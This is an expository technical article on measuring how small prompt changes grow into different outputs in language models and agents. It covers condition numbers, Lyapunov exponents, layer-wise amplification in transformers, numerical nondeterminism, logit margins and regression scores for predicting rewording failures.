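# Measuring how small prompt changes grow into different behaviour in language models and agents

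## What it means for a small change to grow

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to respond differently when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text that continues a given text one small piece at a time. Measuring sensitivity is fairly simple for a single answer, since one can add a line break or swap a synonym and see whether the answer changes. It is harder for agents, in which a model works in a loop, choosing actions such as database queries and reading the results before it chooses again. A different first action changes the information the model has when it chooses the second, so two runs that began almost alike may end with little in common.

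Numerical analysts use condition numbers to describe how strongly a calculation magnifies errors in its input, and physicists who study chaos use Lyapunov exponents to describe how fast two nearly identical states of a system move apart. Researchers now apply both of these older tools to language models, but the fit is imperfect because of how the models run.

### From tokens to trajectories

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. From the text so far, called the context, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a decoder selects one token, and that token is added to the context for the next computation. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-support case in which four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0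 and −1.0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

The decoder divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the top token. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest scores, here 1.15. At this setting, a perturbation (a small change to the input that should not change what a correct system does) has to close that gap to change the chosen token.

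An agent runs a second loop around the first. In Hydari and Iqbal's account, each round begins from a state that consists of the user's goal, the conversation, any retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model writes an output, the surrounding program parses it as an action, the environment returns an observation, and the program adds everything to the state. In a refund dispute, the action might be a query to the order database and the observation a customer record. The trajectory is the ordered record of all the tokens, thoughts, actions and observations in the run.

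### Why two runs differ

Two trajectories of the same agent can diverge because someone changed the input, which is the case of interest here. But the decoder may also have sampled different tokens, the hardware may have rounded numbers differently, or the environment may have changed between runs, for example if a web page was updated, a database row moved, or a service timed out.

Hardware can change a model's output even at temperature zero. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and fast routines on graphics chips choose the order according to the shape of the job. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore produce different tokens alone and in a batch with other requests, because an error in the last digit is enough to swap two nearly equal top scores. *Understanding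 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When only the serving set-up changed, the probability of the top token varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.002 to 0.005 in the number format BF16, and below 0.001 in FP16, which keeps three more bits of precision. Many flipped tokens are harmless, since a change such as writing "that" for "the" seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one.

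Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes sampling repeatable under otherwise identical conditions. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that it does not stop a web page from changing. Researchers can record tool results and replay them, but this works only until the agent makes a call that is not in the recording.

### The rerun baseline

A perturbation study therefore needs a rerun baseline, which measures how much runs differ when the input stays the same. If an agent solves a certain task 70% of the time, two independent runs on the same prompt will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An experimenter who runs each prompt once, and sees the original pass and a reworded version fail, has learned almost nothing about the effect of rewording.

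In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrite software without changing its behaviour, then run repair agents repeatedly on both the original and the rewritten code. They estimate the perturbation effect, which is the difference between the two success rates, with a confidence interval. If zero lies well inside the interval, the runs have not shown an effect.

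The size of the baseline depends on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 function-calling tasks ten times each at temperature zero. Only one task switched between pass and fail for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But these tasks are short, which leaves little room for differences to build up. For full agent runs, repeated three times, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a standard deviation in success rate of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. In the same paper, a language model graded the same finished trajectories three times, and the grades alone moved by nearly a point, so some of the variation that seems to come from the agent can come from the grader.

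Reruns cost money, so researchers limit them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) runs each unmodified configuration three times and applies the resulting noise estimate to modified configurations, most of which it runs only once. This assumes that the modification doesn't change the noise, which the study checked by repeating nine of the modified cases. Three runs still give only a rough estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

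Comparing spreads measured in different units can also mislead. The average score over 150 independent tasks varies about twelve times less than the outcome of a single task (the square root of 150 is about 12). Comparing the spread of single-task outcomes under rewording with the spread of whole-test scores under rerunning will therefore show a large apparent effect that comes mostly from the averaging.

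### The condition number

Let f be a function that turns an input x into an output f(x), and let δ be a change to x. The relative condition number is the largest ratio of relative output change to relative input change, in the limit of very small changes:

κ(f, x) = lim (ε → 0) max [ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ] ÷ [ ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖ ], over all nonzero δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖x‖

The double bars stand for a norm, a chosen way of measuring size. For a smooth function the formula shortens to

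κ(f, x) = ‖J‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where J is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and ‖J‖ is the most by which J can stretch any vector. Subtraction gives a simple example. With f(x) = x − 1 and x = 1.001, the condition number is 1,001. Raising x by one hundredth of a percent, to 1.0011, raises the output from 0.0010 to 0.0011, which is ten percent.

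A condition number applies only at one point, and at x = 3 the same subtraction has a condition number of only 1.5. It also covers only very small changes. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the relative output change by κρ + Cρ², where ρ is the relative input change and C is a constant for the neighbourhood. The squared term hardly matters for rounding errors, but it may well dominate for a reworded sentence, and then κ is a poor guide to how much the output will change.

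The condition number also depends on the choice of norm. Their formulas for RMSNorm, a rescaling step inside many current models, give very different values for the same function. With equal scaling weights, the condition number is 1 if one measures input and output by ordinary vector length, and below 2 if one compares them entry by entry. If one measures the input by its largest entry and the output entry by entry, the condition number grows without limit as any entry approaches zero.

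The main limitation of the condition number is that it describes a single application of f, while an agent applies its model repeatedly to inputs that its earlier outputs helped to make.

### The Lyapunov exponent

For repeated application, let δ₀ be the initial separation between two trajectories and δₜ the separation after t steps. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the logarithm of the separation grows:

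λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (‖δ₀‖ → 0) (1/t) · ln( ‖δₜ‖ / ‖δ₀‖ )

While the separation remains small, it behaves roughly like ‖δ₀‖ · exp(λt), so it grows exponentially if λ is positive and shrinks exponentially if λ is negative. Physicists call a deterministic system chaotic when λ is positive and its trajectories stay bounded without settling into a repeating pattern.

Nobody can run a model forever, so in practice researchers estimate a finite-time exponent over K steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives it as

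Λ(K) = (1/K) · ln σ( J₍K−1₎ ⋯ J₁ J₀ )

where the J's are the Jacobians of successive steps and σ is the largest stretch that their product can produce. It is tempting to measure the worst stretch at each step and multiply, but that can badly overstate the growth. Suppose one step doubles the first coordinate of a separation and halves the second, and the next step does the reverse. Each step has a worst-case stretch of 2. Together they return every separation to its original size, and the exponent is zero.

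An average exponent doesn't show when the growth happens. An average of 0.1 over ten steps can describe a separation that grows by about a tenth at every step, or one that stays constant for nine steps and then nearly triples. The difference matters to anyone trying to catch a failure before it happens.

A Lyapunov function is something else, despite the shared name (both come from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov). It is a quantity V that equals zero at a desired resting state, is positive everywhere else nearby, and provably falls at every step:

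V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region other than the resting state

For the rule "halve x", V = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. A Lyapunov function proves stability for all starting points close enough to the resting state. A Lyapunov exponent is a rate measured along particular trajectories, so it doesn't prove this. In 1930 the mathematician Oskar Perron constructed an unstable system whose linear approximation has only negative exponents. If some score of an agent's drift fell at every turn in a hundred test conversations, that would be encouraging evidence, but we could call the score a Lyapunov function only with a proof that also covers the untested conversations. There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function.

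### A worked example, and saturation

If two trajectories start one millionth apart and separate at an exponent of 0.5 per step, each step multiplies the distance between them by about 1.65. The distance reaches 1 after ln(1,000,000) / 0.5 ≈ 27.6 steps. Starting a thousand times closer delays this by only about 14 steps. This is why better instruments extend the range of weather forecasts so little.

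Distance cannot keep growing exponentially if its measure has a maximum. A measure based on shared words reaches its maximum when two texts have no words in common. Saturation is the point at which two trajectories are as far apart as the measure allows. With a maximum of 1, the example runs as follows.

| Step | Distance without a ceiling | Distance with a ceiling of 1 | Average growth rate since the start, with the ceiling |
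|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | – |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 56 | 1.4 million | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.14 |

The last column keeps falling because the growth is divided by a larger number of steps, not because the system has become more stable. A valid estimate uses only the growth before saturation, and for text that period can be very short. If a reworded prompt starts at distance 0.1, the distance can grow only tenfold, which takes five steps at the same exponent.

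### What language adds

The classical definitions assume a system that moves smoothly through a fixed space for a long time. Language models differ from such a system in four ways.

Because tokens are discrete, a change to text cannot be made arbitrarily small. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) therefore makes small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The experiments used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at temperature zero. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens while the difference between their internal numbers persisted and sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs separated abruptly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern badly, and the researchers concluded that they could not obtain a robust overall exponent. They recommend counting the tokens until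 the first difference instead.

The state also keeps growing, because each new token lengthens the context. As Farid notes, the system can never return to an earlier state, so the usual theorems about long-run behaviour do not apply directly. Divergence can depend on the model still attending to old text. When Jaca and colleagues limited how far back the model could attend, the divergence vanished at certain intermediate limits, because identical new tokens filled the window and the altered prompt dropped out of it.

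There is also no standard distance between texts. "Approve the refund" and "deny the refund" differ by one word but have opposite consequences. Jaca and colleagues tried several distances on the same pair of runs, and some showed a gradual separation where others showed a sudden step. The choice of distance would matter less in a classical system, because two distances that always agree to within a factor of ten give the same exponent in the long run. Over 1,000 steps, that factor can shift the estimate by at most 0.0023 per step. Over ten steps, it can shift the estimate by up to 0.23 per step, enough to change the sign of a small exponent.

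Runs are also short, which makes the other three problems worse. Farid puts the number of layers, the successive processing stages inside a model, between 6 and about 100. An agent may finish its task in twenty rounds. Only finite-time exponents make sense for runs this short, and their error bars are wide.

A "step" can be a layer in one pass through the model, a token of the answer, or a turn, meaning a round of an agent's loop or an exchange in a conversation. One token takes a full pass through the layers, and one turn may take hundreds of tokens plus a reply from a user or a tool. Researchers have measured exponents over layers and, for committees of models, over rounds of discussion, but Farid lists the exponent over tokens as an open problem. These rates are not interchangeable, since an exponent of 0.5 per turn averages 0.001 per token when each turn takes 500 tokens. The 28 steps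 of the worked example would be a single pass through a smallish model if the steps are layers, a sentence or two of text if they are tokens, and a long conversation if they are turns.

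## How a small change grows or fades inside one pass through the model

A changed prompt can lead to a different word only if the difference lasts through the model's stack of layers. A mid-sized model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one can enlarge the difference, shrink it or change its direction.

### What one layer does to a difference

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) for every token in the context. The vectors start out as the token embeddings, and every layer adds something to them. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. Budzinskiy and colleagues write one layer as two updates:

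x → x + A(N(x)), then x → x + F(N(x))

Here N is normalisation, A is attention and F is a feed-forward network.

The feed-forward network works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It can stretch a difference by at most the largest stretch of the first matrix, times that of the second, times the steepest slope of the nonlinear function. The slope contributes little (it stays below 8/7 in GPT-2), so large stretches come from large weights.

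Attention moves information between tokens. Each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from itself and the tokens before it, and a softmax sets the weights. Changing one word of the prompt changes both the vectors and the weights. The change in the vectors has a fairly limited effect, because averaging doesn't enlarge differences. The change in the weights can have a much larger effect, because its upper bound rises with the square of the size of the incoming vectors. In the analysis by Budzinskiy and colleagues, the upper bounds on both effects are independent of the prompt's length.

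Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard length before attention and the feed-forward network use it. For RMSNorm with equal scaling weights g, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the Jacobian is

J = (g / ‖x‖) · (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

The first factor divides any difference by the length of the vector, so the same difference comes out smaller when the residual stream is longer. The second removes the part of the difference that points along the vector.

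The "x +" in each update is the residual connection, which copies the existing difference forward unchanged. Without it, the sensitivity of a deep transformer falls rapidly with depth, until different inputs become almost indistinguishable inside the model. The residual connection restrains growth only indirectly, because the additions usually lengthen x and normalisation then divides by a larger number.

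Suppose a prompt change shifts a vector of length 10 by 0.1, and after one layer the vector's length is 20 and the difference is 0.15. The absolute difference has grown by half, while the relative difference has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Two researchers could therefore correctly describe the same layer as amplifying or damping the change, depending on which measure they use.

### How the gains compound

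If every layer multiplies a difference by 1.1, the difference is about 21 times larger after 32 layers, whereas a factor of 0.95 per layer shrinks it to about a fifth of its original size. As exponents per layer, these gains are 0.095 and −0.051, so a fairly small change in the exponent can turn strong growth into strong decay.

Real gains vary with depth. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a bound in which the m-th update multiplies an absolute error by at most about 1 + χ/m^υ, where χ reflects the size of the weights and υ describes how fast the residual stream grows. With χ = 0.1 and 64 updates (two for each of 32 layers), an error can grow at most about 450-fold if the stream doesn't grow (υ = 0), 4.2-fold if υ = 0.5, which is typical early in training, and 1.6-fold if υ = 1.

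Trained models have a χ far above 0.1. For GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the bound is so large that the researchers call it practically vacuous. They therefore measured the actual error by comparing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with 64-bit arithmetic on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The absolute error grew exponentially with depth in the trained model, though slowly, and grew more slowly than exponentially when the weights were random.

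They also multiplied the matrices that write into the residual stream by a constant. In the random model, the error and the stream grew together, so the relative error barely changed. The trained model departed from this pattern when the constant rose from 2 to 5, because the stream itself began to grow differently. Larger weights alone therefore need not increase the relative error.

### Why worst cases seldom multiply

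The worst-case stretches of successive layers multiply in full only if their directions line up. *MSign* (2026), a paper on unstable training, states how much this alignment matters. If each of L layers stretches some direction by at least M, and neighbouring layers have an alignment of at least a (with 1 for a perfect match), the stack as a whole stretches some direction by at least

(aM)^L / a

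With 32 layers and M = 2, perfect alignment stretches a small change by a factor of four billion. An alignment of 0.6 guarantees a factor of only about 570, and below 0.5 the guaranteed stretch no longer grows with depth.

In trained models, the directions one layer writes to most strongly align poorly with the directions the next layer responds to most strongly. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples, and found that the two sets of directions overlapped at or near the rate expected by chance.

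They then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and calculated the effective rank of the result, which is the number of directions that share the total stretch. It was 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the narrowing comes largely from training.

The direction of a change therefore matters as much as its size. A random change in 4,096 dimensions has only about 4% of its length inside any given seven-dimensional subspace, so most of it will fade relative to the part along the few favoured directions. But a change of wording isn't random. The favoured directions presumably carry information that helps to predict the next token, and the change caused by a new word may well lie along them, so random noise is a poor substitute for rewording.

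### Changes as small as rounding errors

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied changes so small that they compete with the rounding of the computer. Their measure is the absolute directional condition number:

κ(f, x, v) = ‖J(x) v‖ ≈ ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε, for very small ε

Here x is the input embedding, v is a direction of length 1, and f(x) is the last hidden vector, from which the model computes its scores. This measure is taken along one direction, while the relative condition number uses the worst direction and adjusts for the sizes of the input and output. If the embedding had length 1 and the final vector length 100, an absolute value of 615 would correspond to a relative value of about 6.

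The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in 32-bit arithmetic. For Llama and the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian stretches its most sensitive direction by 615, the fiftieth by 31 and the last by almost nothing. When the researchers varied ε, they found three regimes:

- In the signal-dominated regime, for example at ε = 0.1, the response follows the Jacobian. Sensitive directions grow more than insensitive ones.
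- In the chaotic regime, around ε = 10⁻¹⁰, direction hardly matters. Rounding errors that arise in the early layers spread through the later ones, and the ratio of output change to input change becomes very large even along directions that the Jacobian almost erases.
- In the constant regime, at still smaller ε, the change rounds away and the output stays identical to the last bit.

The largest change that left the output identical averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over all 4,096 directions. It mostly varied by a factor of about three from one direction to another, although the Jacobian multiplies the size of a change by anywhere from 615 to nearly zero, depending on its direction.

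Islam and colleagues tested how common the jumps are by increasing ε in tiny steps and dividing each change in the final vector by the step size. They used 100 prompts from each test set on Llama and ten from each on GPT-OSS. The test sets included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, which contains harmful requests.

| Model and prompts | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest change in the final vector | Mean logit margin |
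|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8.8 million | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 3.8 million | 0.00010 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 0 | 260,000 | 0.00034 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 0 | 680,000 | 0.00029 | 0.62 |

The median is zero because most steps changed nothing. The mean is very large because the rare jumps are divided by a tiny step. For example, a jump of only 0.0001 across a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a ratio of ten million. In three of the four rows, the smallest logit margin during the sweep equalled the mean margin to four decimal places, so the next token never came close to changing.

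Such small jumps matter when the two best tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted an embedding until the top two scores were nearly equal, then recorded the top token at each point on grids with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. They found between 779 and 866 separate regions per grid, where a smooth function would give two areas with a clean border. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. This happened even in a grid that included the least sensitive direction. Because they created the near-tie on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary prompts produce one.

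One of the paper's tests suggests that the chaos comes from the arithmetic rather than the model. A single measurement gave a directional condition number above 900, which is impossible for the exact function, whose maximum is 615. Averaging 100 runs with tiny random noise added brought the estimate close to 600. Changing the number format also pointed to the arithmetic. The coarser BF16 format moved the regimes to larger changes and 64-bit arithmetic moved them to smaller ones, although neither removed them.

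For a study of rewording, these results mostly concern the rerun baseline. Replacing a word changes its embedding by far more than 10⁻¹⁰, which puts the change in the signal-dominated regime. In a smaller model, Jaca and colleagues likewise found that the response was nearly proportional to the change, down to a floor set by 16-bit rounding. Islam and colleagues also attribute reported failure rates of 23% to 31% in multi-agent systems to rounding, but this remains a conjecture because they ran no experiments with agents.

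### Exponents over layers

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lyapunov exponent between any two layers of a pass, treating each layer as a time step. The paper calls this a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" because each layer is a different function and the number of layers is finite.

They tested a 40-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. With the input "Cats are animals", they changed a single entry of a hidden vector, for example by 0.01, and checked every entry of the later output. An entry counted as divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation. Shallow layers mostly converged and deep layers mostly diverged, so they conclude that the deep layers contain chaotic regions.

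The entry-by-entry comparison weakens this conclusion. If a change of 0.01 in one entry becomes a change of 0.001 in all 5,120 entries, every entry counts as convergent, even though the difference between the two vectors is now seven times as long. The residual stream in this model also grew by about 8% per layer through most of its depth, so a difference could grow in absolute terms without growing relative to the stream. The depth profile also doesn't carry over to other models and measures, since Jaca and colleagues saw differences grow in the first layers and shrink in the last.

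A second experiment set the smallest 5% of the activations to zero after every layer, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This result shows that small activations matter, which is a less surprising claim than the sensitivity to initial conditions that Li and colleagues infer from it. Sensitivity to initial conditions concerns one small change at the start, whereas this experiment changed the activations 40 times, once after each layer.

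Farid measured whole vectors and followed them over training, in two small models from the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout the training run. The exponent for layer ℓ subtracts the growth of the residual stream:

Λ̃(ℓ) = ln σ(ℓ) − ln( ‖x(ℓ+1)‖ / ‖x(ℓ)‖ )

where σ(ℓ) is the largest stretch of that layer's Jacobian. The contexts were 16 tokens long, and the values are means over eight prompts.

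| | Pythia-70M (6 layers), start → end of training | Pythia-160M (12 layers), start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers, relative to the stream | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole stack, absolute | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence (1 = worst cases multiply fully) | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

By the end of training, a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction about tenfold relative to the stream. The exponent of the whole stack rose far less, because the sensitive directions of successive layers became less aligned. In Pythia-70M, multiplying the largest stretch of each of the six layers gives a total stretch of around a hundred million, but the measured stretch was about a thousand.

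Comparing exponents per layer can make a deeper model look more stable than it is. Over a complete pass, both models stretch their most sensitive direction roughly a thousandfold, but the larger model has about half the exponent per layer because it has twice as many layers. The total stretch is more informative, since users only see the output of a complete pass.

In a classical system, a measured exponent can be used to predict the separation after further steps because the same rule keeps applying. Llama has only 32 layers, and their exponents could not be used to predict what an added layer would do. The idea does fit the very wide networks with random weights that Farid describes, because their layers are all statistically alike. In those networks, a single factor per layer determines whether nearby inputs merge or separate with depth. Training removes that uniformity. Fernando and Guitchounts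 found that only 17% to 30% of the directions expand in Llama's middle layers, with broader expansion before and after, so an average over depth does not describe any particular layer.

A large exponent isn't necessarily a fault, either. Farid cites work on simple trained classifiers in which the exponents were largest along ridges between the classes. A network that has to give two similar inputs different labels must pull them apart somewhere, and a language model has to do the same with "approve the refund" and "deny the refund". A large stretch is evidence of fragility only if it occurs between prompts that mean the same thing, and none of these layer-wise experiments compared paraphrases.

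### Models that reuse their layers

Looped transformers come closer to the classical setting because they run the same block of layers several times. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes two such models. Ouro-1.4B runs 24 layers four times. Huginn-0125 runs two layers, then loops through another four layers 32 times, then runs two final layers. Huginn starts the loop from random noise and feeds the encoded prompt back in at every repetition, a technique called input injection.

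*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* reports the full spectrum of exponents for both models, with one exponent for each independent direction. Ouro is mildly chaotic, while Huginn converges in every direction. Measurements at eight checkpoints show that Huginn's convergence appeared early in training and persisted.

In both models, the exponents are small because large expansion and compression effects nearly cancel. In Ouro these effects are spread over 25 sublayers, while in Huginn they cancel almost entirely between the component that injects the prompt and the first layer of the loop. Convergence therefore depends on the balance between these two parts, and input injection doesn't guarantee it. Ouro's usual four repetitions are very few for estimating a long-run rate, and the study's conclusion covers only the finite-time dynamics it measured.

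Even in Huginn, convergence has exceptions. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of rounding the intermediate results the model stores for attention, which saves memory. The rounding errors generally added up only weakly, but nine of 64 sequences had a direction along which changes grew during the middle loops. In one case, errors in the eighth loop alone changed the next-token probabilities nearly 900 times more than a linear estimate from the Jacobian predicted. A local measure like the Jacobian can therefore miss a large response that begins only once the change reaches a certain size.

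Huginn can also converge and still be sensitive to its prompt. Take the rule x → 0.5x + p, where p stands for the injected prompt. Two different starting values of x approach each other, with an exponent of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and both end up at 2p. But if p changes by 0.01, the end point moves by 0.02. The effect of the random starting noise fades, while the loop receives the altered prompt again at every repetition, so rewording can have a lasting and even enlarged effect when the exponent is negative.

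## When a hidden difference becomes a different word

A difference that persists through all the layers changes the scores for the next token. At temperature zero, the text changes only if a different token gets the highest score, so a reworded prompt can change every activation in the model and still produce exactly the same answer. Once one token differs, the two runs continue from different output, and the difference between them is no longer small.

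### The margin as a threshold

A model stores an output embedding, a vector wᵢ, for every token i in its vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product of wᵢ with h, the last hidden vector. If tokens 1 and 2 lead, the logit margin is m = (w₁ − w₂) · h, and a change Δh puts token 2 ahead of token 1 when

(w₂ − w₁) · Δh > m

The shortest change that can do this has length m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖ and points along w₂ − w₁. A change at right angles to that direction, however long, doesn't affect the difference between these two tokens' logits, although it may raise the logit of a third token.

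*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; conference title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives an example of a near-tie. Two runs of the same prompt at temperature zero agreed up to a token where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores, so the gap was about 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. In BF16, 0.125 is a single rounding step for scores between 16 and 32.

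### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that a perturbation has a 0.1% chance of flipping each token. If the flips are independent, two runs part within 1,000 tokens with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same calculation gives 10% for an answer of 100 tokens and 99% for a chain of reasoning of 5,000.

Real tokens differ in how likely they are to flip. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, stored at about four bits per weight, on 80 multi-step tool-using tasks. Each task ran once with ordinary computation and once with the server reusing stored results for text it had already processed, which shifts the scores slightly. The table counts the first flip in each task, grouped by the margin in the ordinary run.

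| Logit margin | Tokens | First flips | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

Each token had about a 0.7% chance of flipping on average, but 61 of the 65 flips came from the 4% of tokens with a margin below 1.

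The 63% figure hardly changes if the chance of diverging varies from token to token within an answer. If ten tokens in every thousand have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the result is 65%. Variation between answers matters much more. If one answer in ten has a 1% chance at every token and the other nine have none, the average is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of the pairs diverge.

A changed word also stays in the context, so it can shift the scores in the same direction at many successive tokens. The same small disturbance tends to flip the same tokens each time. When the researchers served the 80 tasks in ten different orders, at least 60 tasks diverged either in all ten orders or in none. A single flip rate per token therefore predicts poorly whether a given prompt will diverge.

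### The Token Constraint Bound

The logit margin alone does not tell us how far the hidden vector can move before the prediction changes, since that also depends on the output embeddings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure that includes them, the Token Constraint Bound:

δ = ε / ‖J‖, where ‖J‖² = Σᵢ oᵢ² · ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, μ is the probability-weighted average of the output embeddings, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities. J is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to h, and ‖J‖ is this time the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To first order, a change in h shorter than δ moves the probabilities by less than ε.

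This guarantee does not ensure that the top token stays the same. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance, each with 50% probability, and their embeddings lie a distance D apart. The formula gives δ = 2.8ε/D, although even a tiny perturbation can decide which token ranks first. With a hundred equally likely tokens, the bound is usually larger, because each probability is small and can change only a little.

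In tests on Llama 3.1 8B over 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens and −0.40 with the logit margin, so it tended to be highest where the model was least confident. Over 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, the correlation with the margin was 0.62. The bound therefore tracks the risk of a flip only when the model is already confident. However, the embeddings also affect the bound. When the researchers moved the competitors' embeddings closer together or further apart without changing any probability, the bound changed in the predicted direction for 90% of prompts.

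Liu and colleagues also used the bound to choose better prompts. Prompts revised to raise it had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under perturbation, compared with 40% for prompts chosen to make the right answer more probable, and average accuracy was nearly the same (72% and 70%). This is the best evidence that the bound is useful. However, the bound ranked two groups of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in the wrong order. It averaged 772 for questions the model answered reliably and 1,983 for ambiguous ones, although worst-case accuracy was 80% for the first group and 15% for the second. The plain logit margin ranked the groups correctly (4.5 and 1.5). Liu and colleagues call the table with these MMLU figures illustrative, so the reversal is weak evidence against the bound.

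A stable prediction can also be wrong. In one arithmetic problem, adding the clarification "7 days" to the question raised the bound from 8 to 47 and lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%.

### Predicting which rewordings cause errors

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried to predict when a reworded question turns a right answer into a wrong one. They first made a local, linear estimate of the change in the margin by multiplying the hidden difference between the two prompts, halfway through the model, by the margin's gradient there. They compared this estimate with the margin itself. In Qwen3-32B, this predicted failures worse than the margin alone did, and the estimated change almost never exceeded the margin, even when the answer changed. A Jacobian taken at one point, which is also the basis of a condition number, was a poor guide to changes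 as large as a rewording.

They then measured what happened to the difference later in the stack. Their score combines three quantities in a logistic regression:

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁M + β₂D + β₃G

M is the margin of the correct option over the strongest alternative on the original question. D, the displacement, is the length of the hidden difference as it enters a chosen range of layers. G, the local gain, is the difference's length on leaving that range divided by D. Risk is lower when M is larger and higher when D or G is larger.

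The researchers rewrote each of 500 MMLU questions in six ways, such as adding irrelevant information or changing the sentence structure. They counted only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. For each test, they removed one whole family of rewrites from the training data, along with every version of the test questions. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random failure above a random success (0.5 is guessing). It also includes results on ReClor, a test of logical reading, where they applied the MMLU score without refitting it.

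| Model and questions | Rewrites | Failures | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 2,394 | 193 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU | 2,568 | 185 | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReClor | 604 | 15 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ReClor | 680 | 14 | – | 0.934 |

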